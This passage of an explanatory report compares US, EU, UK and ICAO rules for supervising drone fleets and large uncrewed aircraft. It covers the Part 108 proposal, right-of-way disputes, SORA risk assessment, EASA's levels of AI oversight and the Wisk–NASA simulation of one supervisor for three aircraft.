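The coordinator would give high-level commands through a simplified interface rather than steer the aircraft. This limit is reasonable for a delivery fleet, and most people who object to it fly one drone at a time.

A group of drone pilots proposed an alternative in DroneXL (2025). They would keep Part 108 largely as it is and add a category of low-risk flights under a certificated remote pilot, who would fly by hand or use simple pre-programmed routes, as in mapping. They reject the simplified interface for these flights and insist that "there must always be a pilot in the loop". This is a sensible addition for mapping and inspection, because it would let a skilled person do work that benefits from skill without forcing delivery companies to employ a pilot for every few drones.

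Drone U's *Part 108*, a set of suggested comments from a pilot training company, makes a narrower request. It accepts that companies rather than individual pilots should hold the authorisation, but recommends that pilots or supervisors keep a manual override in degraded conditions. If the camera or the link is failing, though, the person steering sees less and reacts later. An override makes sense when the link works but the autopilot doesn't, as with the runaway drone at Docklands. At Coventry, however, a backup controller stopped a working aircraft's motors. The FAA could let manufacturers decide whether to include an override, provided they show that it cannot take effect by accident.

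### A 40-drone service under waiver and under Part 108

A hospital group might use 40 drones to carry its own non-hazardous supplies between clinics in 20 square kilometres of suburbs. It carries nothing for other people, so a Part 107 waiver could cover it. In this example, the FAA allows 20 drones per person under either system, the waiver requires observers, and each observer covers one square kilometre.

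| Role | Under waiver | Under Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for the flights | The remote pilot of each flight | The hospital group, with one operations supervisor in charge |
| Watches the drones and intervenes | 2 certificated remote pilots | 2 flight coordinators |
| Watches for other aircraft | 20 observers | Detect-and-avoid equipment |
| Keeps the drones apart | The group's own software and pilots | An FAA-approved data service, possibly the group's own |
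| Vouches for the design | Usually nobody outside the group and the manufacturer | The manufacturer, by a declaration that the FAA accepts |
| Checks that staff are competent | The FAA, by a written test, and the group | The group |
| Reports to the FAA | Serious injuries and damage above $500 | Also flight hours, unplanned landings, lost links and failed data services |
| Staff, without ground crew | 22 | 3 |

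The number of staff falls by 19 because the group no longer needs its 20 observers but adds an operations supervisor. Apart from the observers, the number of people watching the drones stays at two. If the waiver had allowed radar instead of observers, the group would have grown from two people to three. As in McKinsey's estimate of delivery costs, much of the saving comes from replacing observers. Assigning all 40 drones to one coordinator would cut only one more job.

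The group needs only a permit as long as it stays within the limits. If it buys 61 more drones, its fleet reaches 101 and it needs a certificate. It also needs a certificate if it adds one clinic in a Category 4 area, even with no new drones, because the densest place on the routes determines the category. With a certificate, it would have to set up a safety management system and an approved training programme for its two coordinators, though their work would be nearly the same.

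The group would also lose the safeguard of an observer, who might have seen a low helicopter that was not broadcasting its position. The drones would not have to detect such a helicopter unless the suburb lay in busy controlled airspace.

### Who has to see and avoid

Drones now give way to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, they would have priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, with some exceptions. Most aircraft that broadcast do so by ADS-B Out, a transmitter that sends the aircraft's satellite position about once a second. The FAA would also accept approved alternatives, which could be smaller and cheaper. Combining the right-of-way proposal with the separate rules on detection gives the following result:

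| Crewed aircraft | Who gives way | Must the drone be able to detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting its position, anywhere | The drone | Yes |
| Silent, in controlled airspace around busier airports (Class B or C) | The drone | Yes |
| Silent, over a Category 5 city centre | The drone | Yes |
| Silent, taking off or landing at any other airport or heliport | The drone | No |
| Silent, anywhere else | The crewed aircraft | No |

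In the fourth row, the drone has to give way to an aircraft it may be unable to detect. The company can comply only by routing flights well away from small airfields and hospital helipads, which the separate ban on interfering with airport traffic would push it to do anyway.

The last row assigns the duty to the crewed aircraft's pilot, who is the person least able to perform it. Suppose a crop-duster that isn't broadcasting its position flies at 60 metres per second towards a drone approaching head-on at 30. In the 12.5 seconds that a pilot takes on average to react, the gap between them shrinks by 1,125 metres. At that distance, a drone 1.5 metres wide looks about as wide as a 0.8-millimetre grain of sand held at arm's length. The crop-duster's pilot would have to spot it while watching for wires a few metres above a field. The coordinator would not see the crop-duster on the display, so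 nobody could reliably prevent the collision.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed right of way. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warns that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Daleo reports in FLYING that the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private flyers, also fear a higher risk to crewed aircraft. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* notes that aircraft that don't broadcast their position would keep their current priority over drones only near airports and heliports, in Class B or C airspace, and over densely populated areas.

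Not all crewed aviation groups oppose the rule, however. NBAA (2025), which represents more than 11,000 companies that use business aircraft, calls it "foundational". It explains that many of its members are adding drones to their crewed fleets and that some fly only drones.

In a supportive comment published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Furchtgott-Roth argues that the FAA has built in strong safety margins and "notable redundancy". This is more convincing for aircraft that broadcast their position than for those that don't. The drone's receiver, the data service and the coordinator's display may all depend on that broadcast, in which case all three fail when it is missing. Redundancy would require a way to detect aircraft without the broadcast, such as a camera, radar or microphone.

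#### Who should pay

One way to close the gap is to make every crewed aircraft at low altitude broadcast its position, so that drones could avoid it using simple receivers. Private pilots and crop-dusters would have to pay for this. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out for crewed flights below 500 feet (about 150 metres) but dropped the idea because of the cost. Another way is to make drone companies equip every drone to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting. The FAA records complaints that such equipment is prohibitively expensive and that nobody has adequately proven its safety value.

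Drone companies interviewed by Aerospace America generally welcomed the proposal, but Alex Norman, a head of flight operations, asked how different companies would stay clear of other aircraft "and with what equipment". AUVSI, the main trade association for uncrewed vehicles, supports the rule because waivers and exemptions limit growth (AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*). At the Commercial Drone Alliance's event in July 2026, company executives mostly asked for speed and certainty. A quick rule would help them, but if it did not settle what equipment is required, investors would still not know what a compliant aircraft costs.

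Portable transmitters look like the best compromise because they would cost private pilots less than ADS-B Out and give every drone a signal to detect. In its January 2026 notice, the FAA asked whether such devices can warn their users when they stop working. A warning matters a great deal under this proposal because a pilot whose transmitter fails in open country would lose the right of way without knowing it and disappear from the coordinator's display at the same moment. Requiring drones to give way to all crewed aircraft, broadcasting or not, would at least keep the legal duty simple, but it would not make aircraft that aren't broadcasting any easier to detect.

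A 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to AVweb. The finding supports the pilots' groups on the need for a better plan, but it doesn't settle whether crewed aircraft or drones should carry the extra equipment.

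### Supervision or company oversight

The proposal keeps human supervision wherever a company has to use flight coordinators, since they watch the aircraft and can intervene. That probably covers most flights by today's fleets. But if "as needed" depends on the aircraft's design, manufacturers can remove the coordinator from one type of aircraft after another as automation improves. The operations supervisor would remain, but company oversight would replace supervision in flight without any further change to the rule.

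That would be acceptable for many tasks. A company can correct a bad update like the one at Pendleton, or an outdated survey like the one at Tolleson, more effectively than a pilot at a screen can. But a manager who reviews safety reports once a week cannot hold the next launch when a drone disappears. If a company flies without coordinators, its software should have to hold that launch.

The coordinator's lack of independence is a more serious problem. The FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate, which gives the pilot a personal reason to refuse a dangerous flight and an argument against an impatient manager. A coordinator without a certificate risks only a job, which the employer controls. At Docklands, even a certificated pilot went ahead with the flight while a client and the chief executive watched. The FAA could reduce this pressure without bringing back certificates. It could require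 companies to let any coordinator pause the fleet without permission, and forbid them to punish pauses made in good faith.

The proposed reports would help to show whether coordinators are still useful. Companies would report flight hours and unplanned or precautionary landings, so the FAA could calculate the rate of such landings per flight hour. The fact sheet's list omits holds and reroutes, which are probably the most common interventions. A company may not have to report, for example, that a coordinator held a drone for two minutes to let a helicopter pass. If companies also reported these interventions and whether each was needed, the FAA could judge which aircraft still need a coordinator and how many aircraft one coordinator can handle.

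## European and British rules on remote pilots and autonomous flight

In the European Union, the proof an operator must give about its supervisors depends mainly on how much harm the flight could do. An operator flying over farmland can simply declare that it has trained its crew, but to fly over a town it may need an authority to check its procedures and EASA to verify the drone's design.

### Three categories of flight

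The Commission's regulation sorts flights into three categories. The open category is for low-risk flights, which need no prior permission. The drone must weigh under 25 kilograms and stay within sight and below about 120 metres. The specific category covers riskier flights, including most of those beyond visual line of sight. Operators usually need an authorisation from their national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment, although some common types of flight have ready-made assessments. The certified category includes flights that carry people, or dangerous goods that could seriously harm others, and its rules are closest to those for crewed aircraft.

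Automatic drones may fly in the open, specific and certified categories, but EASA says that autonomous drones may not fly in the open category. They need more technical verification than that category provides, since no authority examines the individual operation. Autonomous drones may fly in the specific category, which has a flexible way of checking them, and in the certified category. The ban therefore doesn't imply that autonomous flight is always too dangerous.

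The legal test is whether the pilot can intervene, so a very capable drone may still fly in the open category if its pilot can take control. The regulation requires pilots in that category to be able to keep control except when the link is lost. A lost link therefore does not make a flight illegally autonomous, at least in the open category.

In the specific category, the operator is responsible for procedures, training and the safe operation of the whole system. It designates a remote pilot in command, who is in charge of conducting the flight safely. Several pilots may share the work, but only one is in command. For an autonomous operation, the operator must instead allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks for every phase of the flight. For example, someone must still check the weather and the airspace, even if nobody can steer the aircraft.

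EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) states that high automation may reduce the pilot's workload so much that flights can take place with no means for a pilot to intervene. Low workload is weak evidence that a pilot is unnecessary, since the pilots in the Wing experiment had little to do but still had to pause deliveries in bad weather. An operator that removes the pilot has to show what will happen in the rare situations when the pilot would have needed to act.

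### SORA 2.5, step by step

The usual risk assessment in the specific category is SORA, the specific operations risk assessment, which JARUS developed. EASA adopted a European version of SORA 2.5 in Decision 2025/018/R. The method aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly keep their aircraft apart themselves, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates the aircraft.

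SORA has ten steps. In the first, the operator describes the flight, the aircraft and the area.

#### Ground risk

In step 2, the operator looks up a ground risk class based on the drone's size, its top speed and the most densely populated part of the area where it could come down. A drone up to one metre across with a top speed of up to 25 metres per second scores 4 below 500 people per square kilometre, 5 below 5,000 and 6 below 50,000. Each point represents roughly a tenfold difference in risk.

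In step 3, the operator can subtract points for precautions. Using a light drone that would not break through a roof lowers the score by one point if buildings shelter most of the people below. A parachute can lower it by one or two points, depending on how well it works and how strong the evidence is. A final score above 7 puts the flight outside the specific category.

The area in step 2 includes a contingency volume, a margin around the planned flight area in which a straying drone has to be brought back. For a multirotor drone flying at 10 metres per second, EASA calculates the width of this margin as

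3 + 3 + 1 + 10 + 5.1 = 22.1 metres.

The first three terms cover errors in satellite positioning, position-keeping and the map. The fourth is the distance flown during the one second allowed for the pilot to react, and the last is the braking distance. One second may be reasonable for a pilot steering a single drone, but it is very optimistic for someone supervising several. With the 12.5 seconds from the US Navy study, the margin grows to 137 metres. If the supervisor is busy with another drone for a minute, it exceeds 600 metres.

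Operators may replace EASA's assumptions with measured values, and an automatic geofence can react in less than a second. An operator with several drones per pilot should therefore either use software to stop a straying drone or measure how quickly its supervisors react when they are busy. Otherwise the margin on the map will be too narrow, and the assessment may leave out people at risk.

#### Air risk

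Steps 4 and 5 assign the airspace a class from a (crewed aircraft are very rare) to d (they are common). The operator can lower the class by restricting when and where the drone flies. Using observers who can see the drone and the sky around it lowers the class by one, though never to class a. The observers' warnings should reach the pilot within 15 seconds. A helicopter flying at 51 metres per second covers 765 metres in that time.

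Step 6 sets requirements for avoiding the remaining crewed aircraft. They cover detecting, deciding, commanding, executing and checking the result, a sequence much like a supervisor's. In class b, EASA expects a drone below about 150 metres to avoid traffic mostly by descending quickly. Software can start that descent for five drones at once, which a pilot with five separate controls cannot do.

#### The assurance level

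In step 7, the operator combines the two risks into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI:

| Air risk class | Ground risk 2 or lower | Ground risk 3 | Ground risk 4 | Ground risk 5 | Ground risk 6 | Ground risk 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

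A higher SAIL requires loss of control to be rarer and the operator's evidence to be better. In the busier airspace of class c, the SAIL is at least IV, so a parachute can't bring it down to II.

Losing control has a broad meaning here. An operation is in control while the crew can manage the situation without putting anyone in immediate danger. It is out of control once no contingency procedure can handle the situation, or once the outcome "highly relies on providence". The Docklands light show would have been out of control by this definition when the wind became too strong for the drones to hold position, before most of them fell.

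This definition suits fleet supervision because it covers the time an aircraft spends waiting for help. If two drones need a pilot at once and the one that has to wait can hover safely, the operation is still in control. If the waiting drone has a failing battery and no automatic response, control is already lost because its safety depends on luck, even if it lands harmlessly.

Step 8 deals with drones that escape from the planned area. Step 9 lists 17 operational safety objectives and sets how strictly each applies at the chosen SAIL. Step 10 collects the evidence into a safety portfolio for the authority.

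### What the safety objectives ask of people

Each objective has a level of robustness, which depends on how well a precaution works and how convincingly the operator can show that it does. The level is the lower of the two, so an excellent training course with poor evidence is rated low.

At low robustness, a declaration from the operator is enough, although the authority may ask for the evidence later. At medium robustness, the operator must also identify the evidence, and submit it unless the operator follows a method EASA has published. At high robustness, the authority or a body it appoints verifies the evidence before authorising the flights.

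Six of the objectives deal directly with the crew and its mistakes:

| Objective | At the lowest level | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Theory and practice for normal, abnormal and emergency situations, with refreshers | The authority approves the syllabus and checks the crew's competence |
| Crew coordination | Clear tasks, agreed phrases and training in working together | Wider teamwork training and spare communication devices |
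| Fitness | A policy for declaring oneself fit or unfit for duty | Medical standards, limits on duty hours and management of fatigue |
| Protection from wrong control inputs | No single wrong input in normal flight makes the drone exceed its safe limits | Protection against several errors, including in emergencies |
| Recovery from human error | Safety pins, confirmation prompts or energy monitors that follow good industry practice | Features that meet recognised standards, on an aircraft with a type certificate |
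| Control interface | Clear displays and controls that do not confuse or unreasonably tire the crew | An appraisal of workload, emergency procedures and the priority of alarms |

A seventh, on operational procedures, is stricter because it reaches high robustness at SAIL III, whereas training and fitness reach it only at SAIL V. Procedures must assign tasks clearly and allow for human error. From SAIL II, the operator must show by flight tests, realistic simulation or another accepted method that its contingency and emergency procedures work.

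The fitness objective covers several problems that affect people who watch screens. EASA suggests that operators consider workload, regular breaks, rest and the procedure for handing over control, but at the lower levels these are only suggestions. An operator at SAIL II needs a policy for reporting unfitness, but it does not have to define and log duty and rest times until SAIL III. A supervisor's attention can fade just as quickly during a flight over a field as during one over a city, although a mistake over a field has smaller consequences.

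The objective on wrong control inputs doesn't apply if the operator demonstrates that the pilot is outside the control loop. This exemption is sensible for steering errors, but it should not excuse an operator from considering other mistaken commands, such as a "return" sent to every drone in the fleet when the supervisor meant to select only one. The objective on recovery from human error covers those mistakes, but operators below SAIL III need not show that they meet it.

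The biggest gap concerns workload. Only SAIL VI, where the control interface must meet high robustness, explicitly requires an appraisal of whether the crew's workload stays acceptable in normal and emergency situations. SORA uses the SAIL to match the amount of proof to the possible harm, which is reasonable for expensive hardware tests, but workload is much cheaper to check. An operator could spend an afternoon in a simulator, cause two faults at once and time the response.

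### Several aircraft per pilot

A single SORA 2.5 assessment can cover one or several aircraft, with flights taking place one after another or at the same time. For displays such as light shows, EASA recommends that operators examine faults that could affect many aircraft at once and consult the authority about adapting the method. Operators flying several drones at once should also have a strategy for keeping them apart. The method does not yet assess the risk of collisions between drones, which EASA leaves to a future version.

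EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes new fields in the application and authorisation forms. They record whether one pilot may control several aircraft simultaneously (1:N) and, if so, the maximum number. The forms also allow for m:N operations, in which the operator uses a pool of pilots who share the aircraft.

The number of drones per pilot is not an input to the tables that determine the ground risk, the air risk or the SAIL, so one pilot with five drones can have the same SAIL as five pilots with one drone each. The two arrangements may also have the same risk per flight hour, but only if the drones rarely need help or can wait for it safely. The authority has to judge whether a ratio is acceptable, using the evidence about procedures, training and the interface.

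An operator that uses a pool of pilots should log when command of a drone passes from one pilot to another, because an authorisation for "three pilots and 15 drones" does not itself show which pilot had the duty to land a failing drone.

#### Test flights and ratios

Operators can use test flights as evidence at the lower levels. They need at least 30 flight hours without a loss of control for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. By the same statistics as in the earlier examples, this gives 95% confidence that control is lost less than once per 10, 100 and 1,000 hours respectively.

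However, flight hours can overstate how thoroughly a test has examined the supervisor. Five drones accumulate 300 flight hours in only 60 hours of supervision. If a storm that affects all five occurs on average once per 100 hours of supervision, the test has only a 45% chance of including one. The test could therefore pass without incident because the drones were reliable and the weather was good, without showing how the pilot copes with five simultaneous problems.

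EASA requires the tests to cover the full intended scope and follow the procedures that the operator will use. On a sensible reading, tests with one drone per pilot do not support an authorisation for five drones per pilot. EASA also lets operators build on a good record. For example, after 3,000 hours without a loss of control, an operator can move from areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre to areas with up to 5,000. The other operating conditions must stay the same, so the operator could not also use that record to double the number of drones per pilot.

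### One pilot and five inspection drones

In this invented example, an energy company wants one pilot to oversee five drones that fly from docks to inspect a power line. The scores come from EASA's tables. Each drone is 0.9 metres across and has a top speed of 20 metres per second. They fly below 120 metres, out of the pilot's sight and without observers. The line crosses open country, and the most densely populated part of the area below has 300 people per square kilometre.

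The ground risk class starts at 4 but falls to 3 because the drones are too light to break through a roof and most people below are indoors. The company and the authority agree on air risk class b, which gives SAIL II.

If the line also runs through a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, the ground risk rises to 5, or 4 after the same deduction. With air risk class c over the town, the flight is at SAIL IV:

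| | Country only, SAIL II | Through the town, SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | The company tests its contingency and emergency procedures | The authority also validates the procedures and tests |
| Training | The company declares that it has trained the crew | The company has a syllabus and evidence of the training |
| Fitness | Staff declare whether they are fit for duty | The company also sets and logs duty and rest times |
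| Recovery from human error | No proof required | Evidence that the drone's safeguards meet accepted standards |
| Control interface | The designer evaluates it by inspection or analysis | The designer evaluates it by demonstration or simulation |
| Design of the drone | The designer declares that it complies | EASA verifies the design |

The pilot's job is almost identical on both routes, but the standard of proof differs greatly. The company might avoid SAIL IV by flying the drones so close to the line that crewed aircraft would not normally be there. If the authority accepted air risk class a for the town, the SAIL would fall to III. EASA notes that countries have not fully agreed on which low-altitude airspace qualifies, so the same inspection could need more proof in one country than in another.

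The company writes "5" in the field for the maximum number of aircraft. If its drones needed help as often as those in the inspection simulation by Xu and colleagues, five would take up 47% of the pilot's time, and the pilot would already be busy when nearly half of the problems arose. Ten drones would take up 94%. The SAIL for the country route would be II with either five or ten drones, so the authority has to identify the difference in workload from the company's other evidence.

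Three tests would make that evidence much stronger. The company could cut the link to all five drones at once and check that they don't choose the same landing spot. It could simulate a low battery on one drone while the pilot is dealing with another whose position is uncertain. It could also simulate a storm warning and measure how long it takes for all five drones to land. The authority has good reason to ask for all three, because EASA requires testing of contingency and emergency procedures.

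At SAIL II, however, the authority might grant the authorisation without seeing the test results, because a company that follows EASA's published method for procedures may not have to submit them. An authority that wants to rely on a number in a form should ask for the results behind it.

Security is another reason for caution, because an attacker who compromised one control station could reach all five drones. EASA removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements because it found them disproportionate. It still stresses the importance of a vulnerability assessment, particularly above SAIL III, but the country route is below that level however many drones a control station controls.

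### AI and levels of human oversight

SORA checks the whole operation, while EASA's work on artificial intelligence asks how a developer can show that a learned system is trustworthy and what role remains for people. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the agency grades AI by the authority that the human user keeps. The drone examples here are illustrative:

| EASA's AI level | Division of work | Drone example |
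|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI helps the person perceive or analyse | It highlights a possible crack in an insulator |
| 1B | The AI supports the person's decision | It ranks three landing spots |
| 2A | The AI acts as the person directs | It plans and flies the inspection that the pilot ordered |
| 2B | The AI and the person share decisions, and the person can override it | It reroutes a drone while the pilot supervises |
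| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and the person steps in after an alert | It manages the fleet and calls the pilot about an exception |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it | It chooses a landing spot after the link fails |

Levels 2B, 3A and 3B roughly match JARUS levels 3, 4 and 5, although JARUS grades any automation, whether or not it uses AI. A pilot overseeing five drones would probably work at 2B for some functions and 3A for others.

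In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed guidance on AI trustworthiness, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers the assurance of AI systems, human factors and ethics, and concentrates on Levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists people or works with them. Starting with these levels makes sense because assistance is easier to assess than independent decisions, but the largest savings for drone operators come from Level 3, where one person can handle exceptions for many aircraft. EASA planned a second proposal to fit the general guidance into the rules for individual parts of aviation.

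The proposal also prepares aviation for the EU's AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. A drone supervisor needs much the same abilities, but Article 14 does not apply directly to AI safety components in aircraft that fall under EU aviation law. Instead, the Act obliges the Commission to take the article's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for such components.

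A drone company therefore has to look to aviation rules to find out how its landing software must be overseen. But the Act treats some AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, so it could apply directly to a system that uses a camera to score supervisors' attention.

The indirect route lets aviation specialists translate "stop" into a hold, a diversion or a landing. A general requirement for a stop button could do harm on a drone, since stopping the motors in flight makes it fall. But the indirect route also causes delay, because the oversight requirements reach operators only after the Commission and EASA have written them into aviation rules.

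### The British system

When Britain left the EU, it kept the EU drone regulation, including the three categories and the definition of an autonomous operation, and has since amended it. In April 2025, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) introduced UK SORA, its adaptation of the JARUS method. The basic steps are therefore the same in Britain and the EU. The operator assesses ground and air risk, derives a SAIL and provides the evidence required for that level.

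The British and EU systems differ in who checks the evidence. In Britain, private CAA-approved organisations assess pilots and the technical fitness of drones. The CAA has also introduced remote pilot competence certificates, with higher levels for more demanding flights, including those beyond visual line of sight. In the EU, an operator at SAIL II can declare that it has trained its own crew for the operation, although pilots may also need certificates for particular kinds of flight.

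An outside assessment gives a British supervisor some independence from the employer, which the uncertificated flight coordinators in the proposed US rule would lack. It is less useful as proof that someone can manage a fleet, because a pilot who passes a test with one aircraft has shown knowledge and handling skill, but not the ability to decide which of five drones needs help first. The operator still has to train and test that ability.

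The CAA already permits one crew to fly many aircraft in some circumstances, such as a British light show with 540 drones. The show provides little evidence of how many drones one crew could fly for inspection or delivery, because the organisers kept spectators out of a set area and the drones followed one rehearsed plan.

Under both systems, a supervisor should be able to recognise an abnormal situation, carry out the right procedure, communicate with the rest of the crew and stop work when unfit. Neither EASA's SAIL table nor a pilot's certificate shows whether the supervisor can do these things for several aircraft at once. The CAA's approved assessors could check this with a practical test at the ratio of aircraft to supervisors that the operator wants to use. European authorities could ask for the same test when an applicant enters a number above one in the new form.

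Britain also inherited the EU rule that an operator must allocate the pilot's duties even when no pilot can intervene. While that rule remains, a British operator with an autonomous fleet must name who checks the weather, who answers the fire service and who decides whether the next drone may take off.

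## Supervising large uncrewed aircraft in controlled airspace

An uncrewed aircraft that carries passengers or heavy cargo usually belongs in the certified category. Many will fly in controlled airspace, where air traffic controllers assign routes and altitudes to keep aircraft apart. Controllers mostly give these instructions by voice radio. The pilot reads each one back so the controller can catch a misheard altitude, then complies.

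An aeroplane on final approach can't hover while its supervisor decides what to do, as a delivery drone can. Its supervisor also normally needs a controller's permission to send it elsewhere, whereas the supervisor of a delivery drone rarely speaks to a controller. Some large uncrewed aircraft fly for longer than a working shift. On a passenger flight with no crew in the cabin, someone on the ground also has to respond when a passenger falls ill or smells smoke.

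### How rare a failure has to be

Airliner designers conventionally have to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft will occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Test flights cannot prove this, because by the statistics in the earlier examples, proof would take three billion hours without such a failure, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the components and the number of backups.

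This calculation leaves little room for human error. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor responds wrongly or too late to one emergency in 100, and each mistake destroys the aircraft. Emergencies that depend on the supervisor must then arise less than once in 10 million hours to keep losses below one in a billion hours. If extra aircraft distract the supervisor so much that one response in 10 fails, such emergencies must arise less than once in 100 million hours. The automation would have to become ten times more reliable to keep each aircraft as safe as before.

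### ICAO's two kinds of uncrewed aircraft

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for international flights. It calls an uncrewed aircraft remotely piloted if someone pilots it from a remote station. ICAO's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS) Concept of Operations for International IFR Operations* (2017) puts autonomous aircraft in a separate group because they do not allow a pilot to intervene. IFR stands for instrument flight rules, under which airliners normally fly.

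ICAO's test is therefore almost the same as the one in EU law. An air taxi that flies itself from take-off to landing is still remotely piloted if a person on the ground has the means to manage its flight. According to *autonomous aircraft*, a glossary entry from Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, ICAO has used this definition since at least 2011, when it described the remote pilot's functions as essential to safe and predictable flight. ICAO left fully autonomous flight out of its work in 2011 and again in the 2017 concept. The concept also excluded carrying passengers and having one pilot control several aircraft at once, although ICAO expected to address the second later because operators were already working on it.

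In the ICAO working paper *Automation and the Changing Role of the Pilot* (2022), Canada and Japan asked ICAO to review its definitions. ICAO defines piloting as manipulating an aircraft's flight controls, which the supervisor of an automated fleet may never do. They also asked whether air traffic controllers would talk to a person or a system when nobody directly supervises a flight, and who would be liable for a failure.

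Canada holds that a person must remain responsible for the safety of every flight, even a fully autonomous one, though "pilot" may not be the right word for that person. Under this view, a dispatcher could be responsible for a flight without being able to steer it, but the standards ICAO has written so far would not cover such a flight.

### What the remote pilot must do

ICAO's standards for operating remotely piloted aircraft internationally are in Annex 6 Part IV. They took effect in July 2024 and apply from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. When the Council adopted them, ICAO said international flights would require a licence for the remote pilot, a certificate of airworthiness for the aircraft and a certificate for the operator.

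The standards cover the certified category, so they don't apply to most delivery drones. ICAO encourages countries to use them for domestic flights too, but does not oblige them to. Fiji has already copied them into its national rules. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft Part IV* (2025) sets out the pilot's duties in detail:

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole flight | The remote pilot in command is responsible from the moment the aircraft is ready to move until it has stopped and its engines are off |
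| Crew at their stations | They stay there en route, except for duties connected with the flight or physical needs |
| Handover to another station | The first pilot remains responsible until the second confirms control; only one station controls the aircraft at a time |
| Poor command link | The pilot declares the link lost if it is too poor to manage the flight safely and in time |
| Lost link | The aircraft follows a pre-programmed, predictable path; the pilot tells air traffic control as soon as practicable |
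| Emergency landing | The pilot puts the safety of people on the ground before recovery of the aircraft |

A link can be declared lost while it still partly works, because an aircraft that responds to only some commands is unpredictable. Once the link is declared lost, the aircraft follows a stored path known in advance, so a controller can clear other traffic from that path. Where transponders are required, the aircraft also sends the code 7400 to show that it has lost its link. If three aircraft share a network that fails, all three follow their stored paths, but one supervisor may have to call several controllers at once.

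The handover rules address the danger behind the Coventry crash, in which a second controller stopped a working drone's motors. The station about to take over may watch, but should send no commands until it has control. The first station must be able to take the aircraft back if the handover fails.

Long flights make handovers routine. When one pilot relieves another at the same station, the briefing must cover at least ten items, including faults, nearby traffic, the current clearance, weather, fuel and the state of the link. If a briefing takes three minutes per aircraft, a supervisor needs nine minutes to hand over three aircraft and an hour to hand over 20. Staggering the transfers would help, but each aircraft would still need a briefing.

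The emergency landing rule makes sense for cargo flights because it sacrifices a replaceable machine to protect bystanders. With passengers on board, sacrificing the aircraft may kill them, so the rule would need rewriting. ICAO has left the passages on safeguarding passengers, using oxygen and refuelling with people on board "reserved for future use".

In March 2026, ICAO was also still finalising the framework's provisions on detect and avoid, command links, airports and integration with air traffic control, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO “agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration”*. By the November date, a country could therefore have international standards for licensing the pilot and certifying the aircraft and operator, but not a complete set for flying among airliners.

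### Cargo before passengers

As president of ICAO's Council, Salvatore Sciacchitano said that countries could use the new certification standards in the near term for international cargo flights and aerial work, and that passenger aircraft would come later, according to Freight News. This order makes sense because an uncrewed cargo aircraft has nobody on board, although a heavy one can still kill people on the ground or in another aircraft if it crashes.

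AIN's *International Skies Open Wider with ICAO's Latest Drone Regulations* (2024) presents the Cento, an uncrewed cargo aircraft from MightyFly, as an example of the autonomous aircraft that ICAO's framework covers. By ICAO's definition, however, the framework covers such an aircraft only if a remote pilot can intervene. A cargo company would therefore still need a command link and a licensed pilot for international flights, no matter how capable its autopilot is.

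Carrying cargo adds supervisory work because nobody on board can fight a fire in the hold. ICAO recommends planning the route so that the aircraft can reach a safe landing place before its fire suppression runs out, with a safety margin, commonly 15 minutes. If the suppression system lasts an hour, the aircraft should never be more than 45 minutes from a suitable aerodrome. A supervisor who is busy with another aircraft for five minutes before responding to a fire uses up a third of that margin.

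The pilot also has to know about any dangerous goods, pass that information on at a handover and consider it when choosing an emergency landing site. A supervisor with three cargo aircraft may therefore have to keep track of three loads and three sets of emergency landing sites. Software can display all of this, but it helps only if warehouse staff entered the load details correctly.

### The Wisk–NASA simulation

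Wisk Aero, a subsidiary of Boeing, is developing a four-seat electric air taxi that flies itself while a person on the ground supervises. Wisk Aero's *Wisk and NASA Simulate Multi-Aircraft Autonomous Flight Operations in Controlled Airspace* (2026) describes a test of whether one supervisor can manage three aircraft at once.

The simulation connected Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, with a NASA simulator of an airport control tower with a 360-degree view. The simulated aircraft flew fixed instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, alongside conventional traffic. Wisk's supervisors talked to air traffic controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures. Wisk and NASA wrote scenarios for normal flights and contingencies, including what Wisk calls worst cases.

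The researchers measured how long supervisors took to answer controllers and complete tasks, and how well they understood the situation. They measured workload with NASA's Task Load Index, which asks people to rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure, and the Bedford scale, which asks how much spare capacity they had left.

Wisk announced that the simulation "substantiates the feasibility" of its 1:3 ratio, but the announcement omits the measurements, the contingencies simulated, and the numbers of supervisors, controllers and runs. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists the same measures as the announcement and also gives no results. Flying's headline calling the simulation a "breakthrough" was premature.

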